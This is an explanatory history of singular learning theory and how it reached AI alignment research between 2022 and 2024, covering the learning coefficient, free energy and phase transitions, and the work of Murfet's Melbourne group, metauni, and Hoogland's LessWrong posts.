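# How singular learning theory entered AI alignment research, 2022 to 2024

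## What does singular learning theory say about how models learn?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. It applies to neural networks and many other kinds of model. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it with students and collaborators around 2000. For two decades, few people outside statistics read about it. Between 2022 and 2024, a group of mathematicians in Melbourne and a few online writers brought it to people working on AI alignment.

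AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend, and the research field that works on it has the same name. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, similarly defines it as AI that works without deviating from the designer's intention. Researchers worry that a system trained to do well on examples may acquire aims or habits that the examples never revealed. Much of the field's discussion takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a public site for long essays and comment threads about reasoning and AI. Its team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical alignment research. Anyone can read the forum, but only approved members can post there directly, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

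Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, which are long lists of numbers called weights. They look for the neurons, or groups of neurons, that carry out recognizable steps of a computation. Watanabe sees an obstacle in the fact that many settings of the weights can produce the same behavior, so inspecting one setting does not settle what each weight is for. In many classical statistical models, by contrast, each parameter has a fixed role, and a person can inspect its value to learn why the model gave a certain answer.

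Singular learning theory predates its connection with alignment. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) traces the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, to a 2001 paper by Watanabe. Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, remains the main reference. The theory's main mathematical tool is a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 about simplifying singularities, the points where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip.

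### Regular and singular models

A neural network with one input x and one neuron illustrates the set-up. The network multiplies x by a weight a, sets the result to zero if it is negative (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), and multiplies what remains by a second weight b. The parameter is the pair (a, b), so its dimension, d, is 2. Each parameter value gives a probability distribution over data, in which the observed output is the network's output plus random noise of a fixed size. The true distribution is the unknown process that generates the data. If the model can express it, statisticians call it realizable.

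A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a weighting of all the parameters before any data arrive. After n examples, it updates the prior to a posterior by multiplying each parameter's weight by the probability that parameter gives the data, then rescaling so the weights add up to one. If a parameter's average loss on the examples is L (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each one), the multiplying factor is exp(−nL). Small differences in loss therefore compound, and if one parameter's average loss is 0.01 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other's shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every hundred examples.

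In singular learning theory, "learning" means the change in the posterior as the sample size n grows. Stochastic gradient descent instead updates a single parameter vector to reduce the loss, and researchers dispute whether the theorems carry over to it.

Classical statistics relies on two conditions, and Lau and colleagues call a model regular when it meets both. First, different parameters must always give different distributions. Second, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to tiny changes in the parameter, must be positive definite everywhere, meaning that a tiny change in any direction has some effect. Linear regression ordinarily meets both conditions. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior approaches a bell curve around one best parameter and steadily narrows. A model that fails either condition is singular.

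The one-neuron network fails both conditions. With a = 2 and b = 3, an input of 1 gives an output of 6, and an input of −1 gives 0. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged for every input. All positive pairs with a·b = 6 compute the same function, so the first condition fails. These pairs form a curve, and even an arbitrarily small step along it leaves the function unchanged, so the second condition fails too. The same happens at each hidden neuron of a larger ReLU network if its incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

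Daniel Murfet, who leads the Melbourne group, discussed the scaling symmetry with the podcast host Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said the symmetry makes it easy to see that a network is singular, but is a boring technicality on its own. One could treat each curve of equivalent settings as a single point and go on using classical methods, so the symmetry alone would hardly justify the theory. Classical methods cannot handle degeneracy (the freedom to move a parameter without changing the loss) that differs from one place to another.

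Suppose the correct output of the same small network is always zero and the inputs take both signs. The best parameters are then those with a·b = 0, meaning at least one weight is zero. Plotted on a plane, these parameters form a cross. Away from the center, each point on the cross has one free direction. The center has two, but they can't be combined, because a diagonal step makes both weights nonzero and changes the output. The center is a singularity, and no smooth change of coordinates turns a cross into a line. Watanabe finds that merging all equivalent parameters into one doesn't solve this problem, because the merged space around a singularity generally has infinitely many dimensions.

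### The learning coefficient

In a regular model the parameter count d is a fair measure of complexity. In a singular model it is a poor one, because it includes directions that do nothing. Watanabe's replacement measures how much room there is close to the best parameters. Fix a small tolerance t and collect every parameter whose population loss (the average loss over the whole data distribution) lies within t of the minimum. Let V(t) be the volume of that set, weighted by the prior. As t shrinks toward zero, so does V(t), and the speed at which it shrinks carries the information. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the general law:

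V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(−log t)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, and m is a positive whole number called its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume scales as t^λ. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly and nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the set of good parameters when one halves an already small tolerance.

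Four simple cases show how the law works. In each, K is the loss minus its minimum, and every parameter is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

If K = w1² + w2², the parameters within tolerance t fill a disc of radius √t and area πt. The exponent of t in the area is 1, so λ = 1. Both parameters affect K, and λ is half their number, as in any regular model.

If K = w1² and the model has a second parameter w2 that has no effect, the disc becomes a strip of width 2√t and length 2. Its area is 4√t, so λ = 1/2 and w2 adds nothing to the coefficient.

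If K = w⁴ with a single parameter, the good set is an interval of length 2t^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The parameter isn't free, since any move away from zero raises the loss, but the loss is so flat near zero that the parameter counts for half as much as an ordinary one.

The last case, K = w1²w2², is the cross. When |w1| is below √t, w2 can take any value. Otherwise, |w2| must stay below √t/|w1|. Adding up the permitted widths gives an area of 4√t + 2√t·(−log t). The second term dominates for small t. It contains t to the power 1/2 and one factor of log t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

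| Excess loss K | λ | m | Share of parameters within t = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| w1² (w2 idle) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |
| w⁴ (one parameter) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |

The cross also arises in the one-neuron network when the correct output is zero, because the excess loss is then proportional to a²b². When the correct function has a·b = 6, the best parameters form a smooth curve with one free direction at each point, and λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The two problems have the same learning coefficient and differ only in multiplicity.

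In the AXRP interview, Murfet said that if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares of some of the variables, λ is half the number of squares. With ten variables and eight squares, λ is 4. Watanabe's 2022 review adds two rules for combining functions of separate variables. If K is their sum, its λ is the sum of their λs, and if K is their product, its λ is the smallest of theirs. For the table's examples, these rules give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the disc and min(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2 for the cross.

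General losses do not have such convenient forms, but Hironaka's theorem guarantees new coordinates u in which K becomes a single product of even powers, u1^(2k1)·u2^(2k2) and so on. The change of coordinates also stretches volumes by a factor proportional to another product, u1^h1·u2^h2 and so on. Each coordinate with a nonzero k has a ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For the disc, the new coordinates are given by w1 = u1 and w2 = u1·u2. The loss becomes u1²(1 + u2²), where the second factor can be ignored because it is never zero, and areas stretch by |u1|. The first coordinate therefore has k = 1 and h = 1, so its ratio is 2/2 and λ = 1, in agreement with the area.

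Finding such coordinates for a realistic model is hard. Researchers have worked out λ for several families, including mixture models, Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks (whose neurons only add and multiply). Yet *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes the literature on real thresholds as sparse compared with the literature on their complex-number counterparts. For the networks that engineers train in practice, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

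The coefficient λ equals d/2 in a regular model. In a singular model it is smaller than d/2, provided the prior gives positive weight to a degenerate best parameter. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice in statistics, vanishes at singularities, and with it λ is at least d/2. The coefficient therefore depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, so the same network can have a different λ on a different task. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameter coordinates, unlike older measures of flatness based on the curvature of the loss.

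Restricting the volume calculation to a small ball around a single parameter, such as the weights of one trained network, gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). The global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the best parameters.

### Free energy and generalization

The learning coefficient controls where the Bayesian posterior concentrates. Each parameter contributes its prior weight times exp(−nL), and the free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the sum of these contributions over the region. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by d, the posterior odds in its favor are e^d to 1. The term "free energy" comes from statistical mechanics, and Watanabe's 2024 review compares the two subjects, with the total loss on the data taking the place of a physical system's energy.

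A rough argument connects free energy to volume. With n examples, a parameter whose excess loss is well below 1/n keeps almost all of its weight, since exp(−nK) is then close to 1. One whose excess loss is far above 1/n keeps almost none. The region's total is therefore roughly exp(−nL), with L now the loss at its best parameter, times the volume V(1/n). Putting t = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

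F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

The omitted terms stay bounded as n grows. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly. The third subtracts a small amount for multiplicity. Mathematical work on the subject still starts from this expansion, for example in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026).

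Watanabe's formula generalizes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models, where lower is better. In the same units, the BIC is nL + (d/2) log n, which is Watanabe's formula with λ = d/2 and m = 1, the values for a regular model. With 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the BIC's complexity term is 500 × 9.21, or about 4,605. A singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has a term of about 461.

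The second difference matters more for the later work on neural networks. The BIC applies the same complexity penalty to every parameter setting of a given model, so it can only compare one model with another. In a singular model the penalty varies between regions of parameter space, so regions of a single network compete on both accuracy and complexity.

The formula requires the population loss to be an analytic function of the parameters (one that a power series describes near each point). It also requires the model to have relatively finite variance, a technical condition that keeps the random fluctuations of the loss in proportion to its average. This second condition always holds when the model is regular or can express the true distribution exactly. Watanabe notes that the free energy can behave differently when the condition fails. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear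 how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

The same formula also gives the expected loss on new data. If the learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, its expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when n increases by one. The term nL adds L to that rise and λ log n adds about λ/n, so the expected loss is about L + λ/n. When the model can express the true distribution, L is only the loss from randomness in the data that no predictor could remove. The rest, about λ/n, is the Bayes generalization error.

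For a regular model this gives the classical d/(2n). With 10,000 examples and a true distribution that both can express, the two models above would have errors of 0.05 and 0.005. But the result concerns averaged predictions. Watanabe's 2022 review shows that in singular models the maximum likelihood method, which keeps only the best-fitting parameter, has a lower loss than the Bayesian method on the training data but a higher loss on new data.

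### A phase transition in numbers

Suppose a model has two kinds of solution in separate regions of its parameter space. Solution A is crude and simple, with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Solution B is accurate and complex, with a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20. If m = 1 for both and we leave out the bounded terms, the free energies are 0.10n + 5 log n for A and 0.05n + 20 log n for B, using natural logarithms.

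| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.0 | 97.1 | A |
| 300 | 58.5 | 129.1 | A |
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 188.2 | A |
| 2,325 | 271.3 | 271.3 | equal |
| 2,500 | 289.1 | 281.5 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 684.2 | B |

The two are equal when 0.05n = 15 log n, at about n = 2,325. Before that point, almost all the posterior weight lies with A, even though B fits the data better. Afterwards, it lies with B. The odds are roughly 100 to 1 for A at about 2,220 examples and roughly 100 to 1 for B at about 2,430, so the change is abrupt compared with what came before. SLT calls this a phase transition. In a regular model the posterior only tightens around one answer, whereas here it moves from one region to another, which may be far away. If the two losses had been equal, there would have been no crossing, and the odds in favor of A would have kept growing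 as n to the fifteenth power.

The example also illustrates Watanabe's remark that the region with the most posterior weight need not be the one that predicts best. A learner confined to A would have a loss on new data of about 0.10 + 5/n, and one confined to B about 0.05 + 20/n, so B predicts better once n passes 300. But most of the posterior weight stays on A for about another two thousand examples, because free energy adds up the losses on all predictions since the first example, and B's early losses were so high that it takes a long time to catch up.

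Such numbers may not be accurate, because each unit of difference between the bounded terms of A and B moves the crossing by about 23 examples. The theory guarantees that those terms stop growing, but not that they are small, and in a large network they may not be. Murfet similarly told AXRP that the formula gives a reason to expect phase transitions, but that unknown lower-order terms could prevent them even in toy systems, so somebody had to check whether they occurred.

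Watanabe's 2024 review lists these jumps as one of three difficulties that singularities create for AI alignment. The other two are that the role of individual weights is ambiguous and that there is no principled way to choose a prior when the weights have no fixed meaning. In a regular model, confidence grows gradually during learning, so a sudden change would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Sudden changes are a normal part of learning in a singular model, which makes it harder for an observer to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

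## How did a Melbourne mathematics group come to work on AI alignment?

Watanabe's theory reached alignment researchers largely through Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer who worked at the University of Melbourne until early 2025. He began studying it to understand why deep learning works, and wrote about it before he had thought much about alignment. Much of this history comes from later accounts by Murfet and his collaborators, and at least one of Murfet's dates is wrong.

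### From algebraic geometry to Watanabe's book

Murfet told AXRP that he had spent decades on derived categories, an abstract algebraic tool for studying geometric spaces, and on related questions in string theory. He then spent several years on linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. As a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA in the early 2010s, he watched deep learning take off but regarded it as engineering. AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling persuaded him that it might involve deep science.

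In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Murfet noticed that its neural network still played very well without searching through future moves, which suggested to him that good perception can achieve much of what people credit to reasoning. He thought of mathematics as a wall to which each generation adds bricks, and of his own work as placing a few of them years or decades early. After the match, he saw less point in giving his life to this work, since a machine might soon do it in seconds for a few cents. He lost some of his enthusiasm for his old subjects and grew more interested in how such machines learn.

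The scaling paper came from Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, who found that the errors of several kinds of neural network fall predictably as the training data grow. Murfet thought that a pattern that depended so little on the details of the network was the kind of universal phenomenon mathematicians should study. He compared the situation to the industrial revolution, when steam engines gave people a reason to work out thermodynamics. He has recalled that the paper came out in September 2019, but *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) cites it as a work of 2017. The mistake does not change the order of events, since both dates fall after AlphaGo and before his first papers on the theory.

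Murfet had opened Watanabe's 2009 book once before and put it away because he couldn't believe that geometry could be so useful in statistics. When he came back to it, he knew more about machine learning, and the geometry in it was his own field.

Murfet's new work also drew on his years in logic. In October 2020, according to the list of papers on his website, The Rising Sea, he released *Geometry of Program Synthesis* with James Clift and James Wallbridge. They treated a computer program as a point in a parameter space, with a loss that measures how far the program is from doing what it should. Two programs that correctly compute the same function by different methods both have zero loss, but the loss can behave differently around each, so their learning coefficients can differ. Murfet came to suspect that a large neural network similarly contains several methods of computing the same thing.

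### An invitation to deep learning researchers

Murfet and colleagues released their paper on deep learning the same month. All six authors listed Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics as their address. They wrote for deep learning theorists, who had made little use of Watanabe's work even though statisticians had known for almost twenty years that neural networks are singular. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023) later published a journal version under the same title.

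They objected mainly to the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve around one best parameter. The formula divides by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix that records how the loss curves in each direction. At the best parameters of a singular network, some directions have no curvature, so the determinant is zero and the formula fails. Two recent explanations of why networks generalize had relied on the approximation, although the researchers who proposed them acknowledged the problem. The Bayesian information criterion rests on the same approximation, and anyone who trusted its penalty would almost never choose a large network. Watanabe's formula can give a far smaller penalty, which is the reason for the paper's claim that singularity is good.

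They also criticized the popular idea that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat part of the loss. Suppose that near a best parameter the excess loss is c1·w1² + c2·w2² and so on, with d′ such terms, and that the remaining directions have no effect. The volume of parameters within a tolerance t is then proportional to

t^(d′/2) / √(c1·c2·…·cd′)

The curvatures (the c's) change only the constant, so quadrupling one of them halves the volume at every tolerance. The number of curved directions sets the exponent. When t falls by a factor of a hundred, each curved direction shrinks the volume by a factor of ten. At small tolerances, the number of curved directions therefore matters more than how sharply they curve.

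The experiments were small. In one, Murfet and colleagues took networks with three inputs and three outputs and generated the data from a network of the same shape with random weights, so that the model could express the true distribution. They trained each network to its most probable weights and froze the early layers. They then sampled from the posterior over the last layer, or over the last two, which had 18 weights in total. Averaging predictions over the samples gave a rough version of Bayesian prediction. In theory, the error on new data should be about C/n, where n is the number of training examples and C is generally lower for full Bayesian prediction than for the single best setting of the weights. The researchers estimated C by repeating the experiment with different amounts of data.

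| Early hidden layers | Last two layers | C, single best setting | C, sampling last layer | C, sampling last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear | 10.71 | 6.41 | 9.71 |
| 5 | linear | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling lowered C in all four networks, by 9% to 58%. The Laplace approximation did far worse, with values above 1,000 even for the last layer alone. Murfet and colleagues had considered it sound for that layer, so singularity may not fully explain its failure. They had also expected sampling two layers to beat sampling one, but it clearly did so in only one of the four networks. They suspected that their sampler worked less well in the singular case.

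Another experiment tested whether simpler true functions have lower learning coefficients (λ). The network had five hidden neurons and 21 parameters, and the researchers gave it true functions that needed three, four or five neurons. To estimate λ, they sampled from versions of the posterior flattened to different degrees, called temperatures. Watanabe had shown that the average total loss rises by about λ per unit of temperature, so the slope of a fitted line gives an estimate. They obtained 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. In a regular model of the same size, λ would be 10.5.

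The estimates rise in the predicted order, but only by 0.029 in total, and the standard deviation of the first one is 0.027. They are also surprisingly low. When all five neurons are in use, rescaling each neuron's weights gives five directions in which the loss doesn't change. If the loss curved upward in the other sixteen, λ would be 8. Murfet and colleagues concluded that the loss near the best parameters is far from quadratic. The estimates could also be too low because the sampler explored too little of the posterior.

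They ended with three open problems, none of them about safety: whether stochastic gradient descent behaves like sampling from the posterior, how to estimate λ in large networks, and what happens when no setting of the weights matches the true distribution, as with real data. They suggested that the scaling results might be a sign of new phenomena in that last case.

### The group and its seminars

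Murfet recalls that most of the mathematicians he knew around 2020 thought deep learning was a fad. Susan Wei, a frequent co-author of his, trained as a classical statistician and turned to deep learning after she arrived in Melbourne, according to her University of Melbourne staff profile, *Susan Wei*. Both belonged to the Melbourne Deep Learning Group, which combined research with teaching. Its members saw no point in producing another introductory course when good free ones existed, so they ran short events and tried to build a local community.

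Students did much of the later work. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Liam Carroll describes his October 2021 master's thesis on phase transitions, which Murfet supervised. Carroll sampled the posterior of small ReLU networks while varying the true function, and found both first-order and second-order transitions. In physics, the slope of the free energy jumps at a first-order transition, such as boiling, while at a second-order transition only the slope's rate of change jumps. Carroll later turned the thesis into a series of LessWrong posts.

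Edmund Lau was the first author of the paper on the local learning coefficient. Zhongtian Chen, a doctoral student of Murfet's, led a 2023 study of phase transitions in a very small network. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts wrote a master's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2022), now listed among the introductory references in the Alignment Forum's *Singular Learning Theory*. Of the people around Murfet, Farrugia-Roberts cared most about alignment, and Murfet says Farrugia-Roberts prompted him to read more about it.

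The group's seminars ran on metauni, an online learning community that Murfet founded in January 2021. Its members meet as avatars in Roblox, an online game platform, where they talk by voice and write on virtual whiteboards. Anyone may attend, and subjects have ranged from Euclid to neuroscience. Metauni's events include a reading group on AI safety that Farrugia-Roberts organized and a seminar on Watanabe's theory, which directly follows it in the timetable.

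### A question about alignment

Someone interested in AI safety soon read the Melbourne paper. In May 2021 the Topos Institute, which works on applications of category theory (an abstract mathematics of structure and composition), held a summit with safety researchers. According to the institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), many people in AI safety felt a need for better abstractions, and the organizers thought category theory might supply them. In a report on the summit, Hirsh traces it to exchanges between the institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety. Spivak told the participants in *Cultivating Strategies* (2021) that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, gave $50,000 for the summit.

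Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's slides for the summit, *Singular Information Geometry* (2021), mostly cover the standard geometry of probability distributions, then turn to singular models and cite the Melbourne paper. Because λ is low in such models, Gietelink Oldenziel guessed that existing training methods somehow come close to Bayesian prediction, which would explain why networks with far too many weights work so well. He also asked whether category theorists' methods for building complex systems from simple parts could help calculate λ for large networks. The slides mention artificial intelligence but not alignment.

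Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to Murfet to ask whether the theory was relevant to alignment. Murfet told AXRP that he missed the first email and that Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. His first answer was no. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician was by people like Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who study idealized agents, and it seemed far from statistical learning theory. In another conversation with Gietelink Oldenziel, he said it was not yet obvious to him that deep mathematics could help, and he doubted that alignment was possible.

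Murfet did not date the email. Gietelink Oldenziel knew the Melbourne paper by May 2021, and Murfet dates his first ideas for an application to mid-2023, so the exchange probably took place between those dates.

Murfet has said that he changed his position partly because two of his beliefs conflicted. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in the 1950s and 1960s about machines that pursue the wrong goals. Murfet considered the problem serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. The scaling results then convinced him that AI would work, but he did not connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's question forced him to. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had also shaken him, because it could learn a new task from examples in its prompt. So had an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which made him see how cheap it was to train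 such models compared with building a chemical plant.

His other reason had troubled him since AlphaGo. He found it hard to justify long-term work in pure mathematics if machines were going to do mathematics cheaply within ten to thirty years. His training might still be useful in alignment, and he had already moved most of the way there by taking up learning theory.

### The SLT for Alignment Plan

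Murfet sketched a plan on metauni for using singular learning theory in alignment, under the name "SLT for Alignment Plan". It aimed to connect the theory with mechanistic interpretability. In a 2023 funding application on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Murfet's team describes the plan as a product of metauni's seminars and the first proposal of developmental interpretability.

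Murfet started from the theory's prediction of phase transitions in Bayesian learning. He supposed that a network in ordinary training might go through something similar, and that its internal structure might form in stages. Researchers could then look for the transitions and work out what each one added, instead of trying to understand the finished network all at once. He compared this to the way developmental biologists study how an embryo acquires its parts as it grows. The published agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, takes its name from that comparison.

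The plan's weak step was extending the theory from Bayesian learning to ordinary training, which no theorem justified. Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that the plan had been quite speculative in mid-2023, and that it had been reasonable then to doubt whether the mathematics would lead anywhere.

Murfet later tied the plan to a worry that Nate Soares of MIRI had raised in 2022, that an AI system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. Developers often try to align a system by choosing its training data. Murfet argued that the patterns they add this way may be less deeply embedded in the network than patterns that explain much more of the data, such as arithmetic, and may be the first to fail when conditions change. He hoped that watching structures form would help researchers tell which were deep and which were fragile, but acknowledged that this explanation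 had little support so far.

Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the sketch into a full research agenda. The credit to Murfet comes from close collaborators, in the funding application and in *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced the nonprofit that took up the work. Murfet writes in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct the nonprofit's research.

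## How did online explanations bring the theory to alignment researchers?

At the start of 2023, alignment researchers could learn singular learning theory only from Watanabe's books, a few papers and theses, or the metauni seminars. By the end of June, LessWrong had Jesse Hoogland's popular introduction, the start of his series criticizing rival theories, an interview with Murfet, and Liam Carroll's five-post course.

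Hoogland, who had a background in statistical physics, published *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* in January 2023. He wrote it in the winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, in which established researchers mentor newcomers to alignment. His mentor was Evan Hubinger. Hoogland credited Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars for much of what he knew. Murfet, Edmund Lau and Gietelink Oldenziel commented on his draft. He wrote for readers who knew some calculus and probability, and used pictures to explain the algebraic geometry.

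### The case against flat basins

According to Hoogland, the standard explanation on LessWrong for why networks generalize, meaning they do well on data they have not seen, was that training leads them into flat basins of the loss. The weights settle in a wide basin, where a small disturbance hardly affects performance. In a narrow one, each update moves the weights from one side to the other, and performance varies a lot with new examples.

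Hoogland objected that the low places in the loss landscape are really valleys. Each valley has a "river" along its floor, made up of parameter settings that all have the same minimal loss. The more dimensions the river has, the fewer effective parameters remain.

He also criticized the usual way of measuring a basin's volume, which is to fit a paraboloid to the loss around the trained weights. The method fails when some directions have no curvature. Researchers often get around this by adding a small number to every curvature, but the estimate then depends heavily on that arbitrary number. Suppose the loss is w1² and a second parameter has no effect. The curvatures are 2 and 0, and the volume formula divides by the square root of their product, which is zero. Adding 0.01 to both curvatures makes the estimate finite, but adding 0.0001 instead makes it about ten times larger for the same network.

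Murfet and colleagues had made much the same case against the Laplace approximation to specialists in 2020. Hoogland presented the argument to people who relied on the flat-basin account in everyday discussion.

He then argued that the river's dimension is only a first approximation, and that its singularities determine how well the model generalizes. For example, the loss (x² − y³)² is minimized along a curve with a sharp tip at the origin. Elsewhere the curve is smooth, with one free direction, and λ = 1/2. Near the tip, the parameters with a loss below a small t extend to about t^(1/4) in x and t^(1/6) in y, so their area shrinks as t^(5/12) and λ = 5/12. Every point on the curve fits equally well, but with enough data a Bayesian learner favors the tip. The preference is weak in this case, since the odds after n examples grow only as n^(1/12), or about threefold by a million examples.

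### From singularities to generalization

Hoogland condensed his argument into a chain with a double arrow at each step:

Complex singularities ⟺ fewer parameters ⟺ simpler functions ⟺ better generalization

"Parameters" here means effective parameters, and their number in the theory is 2λ, so the first arrow is close to a definition. Watanabe's formula for a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data is L + λ/n. It supports the connection between fewer effective parameters and better generalization, but only for solutions with the same L.

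The phrase "simpler functions" is the weak point. If "simple" just means a low λ, the phrase adds nothing. Watanabe's theorems do not establish the claim if "simple" has a more ordinary meaning, such as that a short program can compute the function. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) denied that the theory explains generalization in neural networks at all.

Hoogland traced the rivers to symmetries, which are ways of changing the weights without changing the computation. Some symmetries are present at every setting of the weights, and Hoogland found these uninteresting for that reason. One is the rescaling of ReLU neurons. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have a larger one. An engineer can multiply the vectors that pass between layers by any invertible matrix, provided that each layer applies the inverse before using them and the matrix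 again to its output.

Other symmetries exist only at particular weight settings. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Nonzero weights that cancel one another can also change together, as long as they still cancel. A network can change its number of effective parameters during training by forming or breaking such symmetries. Hoogland called this internal model selection and expected phase transitions where the symmetries change.

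He illustrated the process with a sequence of curves, based on a figure in Watanabe's book, in which the singularity becomes simpler as the amount of data grows. Filan later recalled the drawings that often accompany such discussions, in which the posterior moves from a trefoil to a figure eight and then to a circle. The drawings are easy to misread because the curves get simpler while the solutions get more complex.

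### Hoogland's own objections

Hoogland listed ten objections to the theory and took three seriously. One was that its "generalization error" is a theoretical quantity that differs from what machine learning engineers usually measure. Another was that no setting of the weights matches the true distribution of real data, although much of the theory assumes one does. His greatest doubt was about what Bayesian inference has to do with stochastic gradient descent. He thought the results might carry over to any process that lowers the free energy, but he had no proof.

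He dismissed the other seven, some too quickly. He answered the complaint that the theorems describe infinite data by saying that a few trillion tokens (the word fragments on which language models train) are much closer to infinity than to zero. But the complexity term grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the natural logarithm of three trillion is only about 29, so the terms the formula leaves out could still matter.

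He also treated it as unimportant that ReLU networks are not analytic, as Watanabe's theorems require. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the post and called it a solid introduction to an important topic, but disagreed with him on this point. Researchers could study smoother activation functions instead, but she expected λ to be harder to calculate for them. Those functions would also lack ReLU's scaling symmetry, and the theory is especially useful where there are symmetries. She speculated that tropical geometry might extend the theory to ReLU networks directly. Tropical geometry replaces addition with taking a maximum and multiplication with addition, which suits functions made of straight pieces.

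The last of the seven objections was that the theory might just be the flat-basin account in more elaborate language. Hoogland partly conceded this, near the end of a post that had opened by telling readers that statistical learning theory was lying to them. He still expected low curvature to be a useful sign that a particular network will generalize, but thought that singular learning theory answers a different question, why models generalize on average.

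Hoogland said little about alignment. He was most excited about using the theory to predict scaling laws, the regular improvement of networks as they get larger and see more data. One early commenter asked why alignment researchers should want such predictions, since they might mostly help companies build more capable AI. The commenter also asked whether there were any experimental results. Hoogland had mentioned phase transitions in toy models but had not described the experiments.

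### A mathematician's interview and an attack on learning theory

Gietelink Oldenziel soon published a heavily edited interview with Murfet and recommended Hoogland's post as a primer. The interview mainly introduced an established mathematician who had come to take AI seriously, which one of its editors called exciting in the comments, and it covered little of the mathematics. Murfet also discussed how to interest other mathematicians, and thought scaling laws were the best evidence to show them that the subject was deep. Even a new doctoral student of his had first heard of GPT-3 only three weeks earlier.

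Hoogland (2023) took a more combative approach in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, published on 22 February. He worried that he had focused too much on one theory, so he searched the rest of learning theory for alternatives and found little he thought useful. He hoped to save other alignment researchers from repeating the search and to provoke experts into correcting him.

Hoogland mainly criticized the search for upper bounds on a network's error. Classical bounds must hold for every function that a network can represent. Neural networks can fit even random labels, so the worst case is always terrible and the bounds are almost uninformative. Hoogland wanted a theory of the differences between solutions within one network. He thought such a theory could help alignment researchers build interpretability tools, choose better experiments and share a language with experimentalists.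 He also warned that it might help developers build more capable systems, or turn out to be a fascinating distraction.

Readers asked for evidence. Ege Erdil wanted predictions made in advance, since theorists can easily explain a result they already know. A commenter called interstice thought that a good theory should predict nontrivial properties of real networks. By that test, singular learning theory was behind the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks that Hoogland had dismissed. Daniel Paleka doubted that LessWrong's readers could judge the technical claims and told Hoogland to submit a paper to a journal. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence and pointed to the rest of his planned six-part series, *The Shallow Reality of ‘Deep Learning Theory’*. The series page lists four posts. It does not include the one he had announced on what makes singular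 learning theory different, although the fourth, on generalization, covers some of the same ground.

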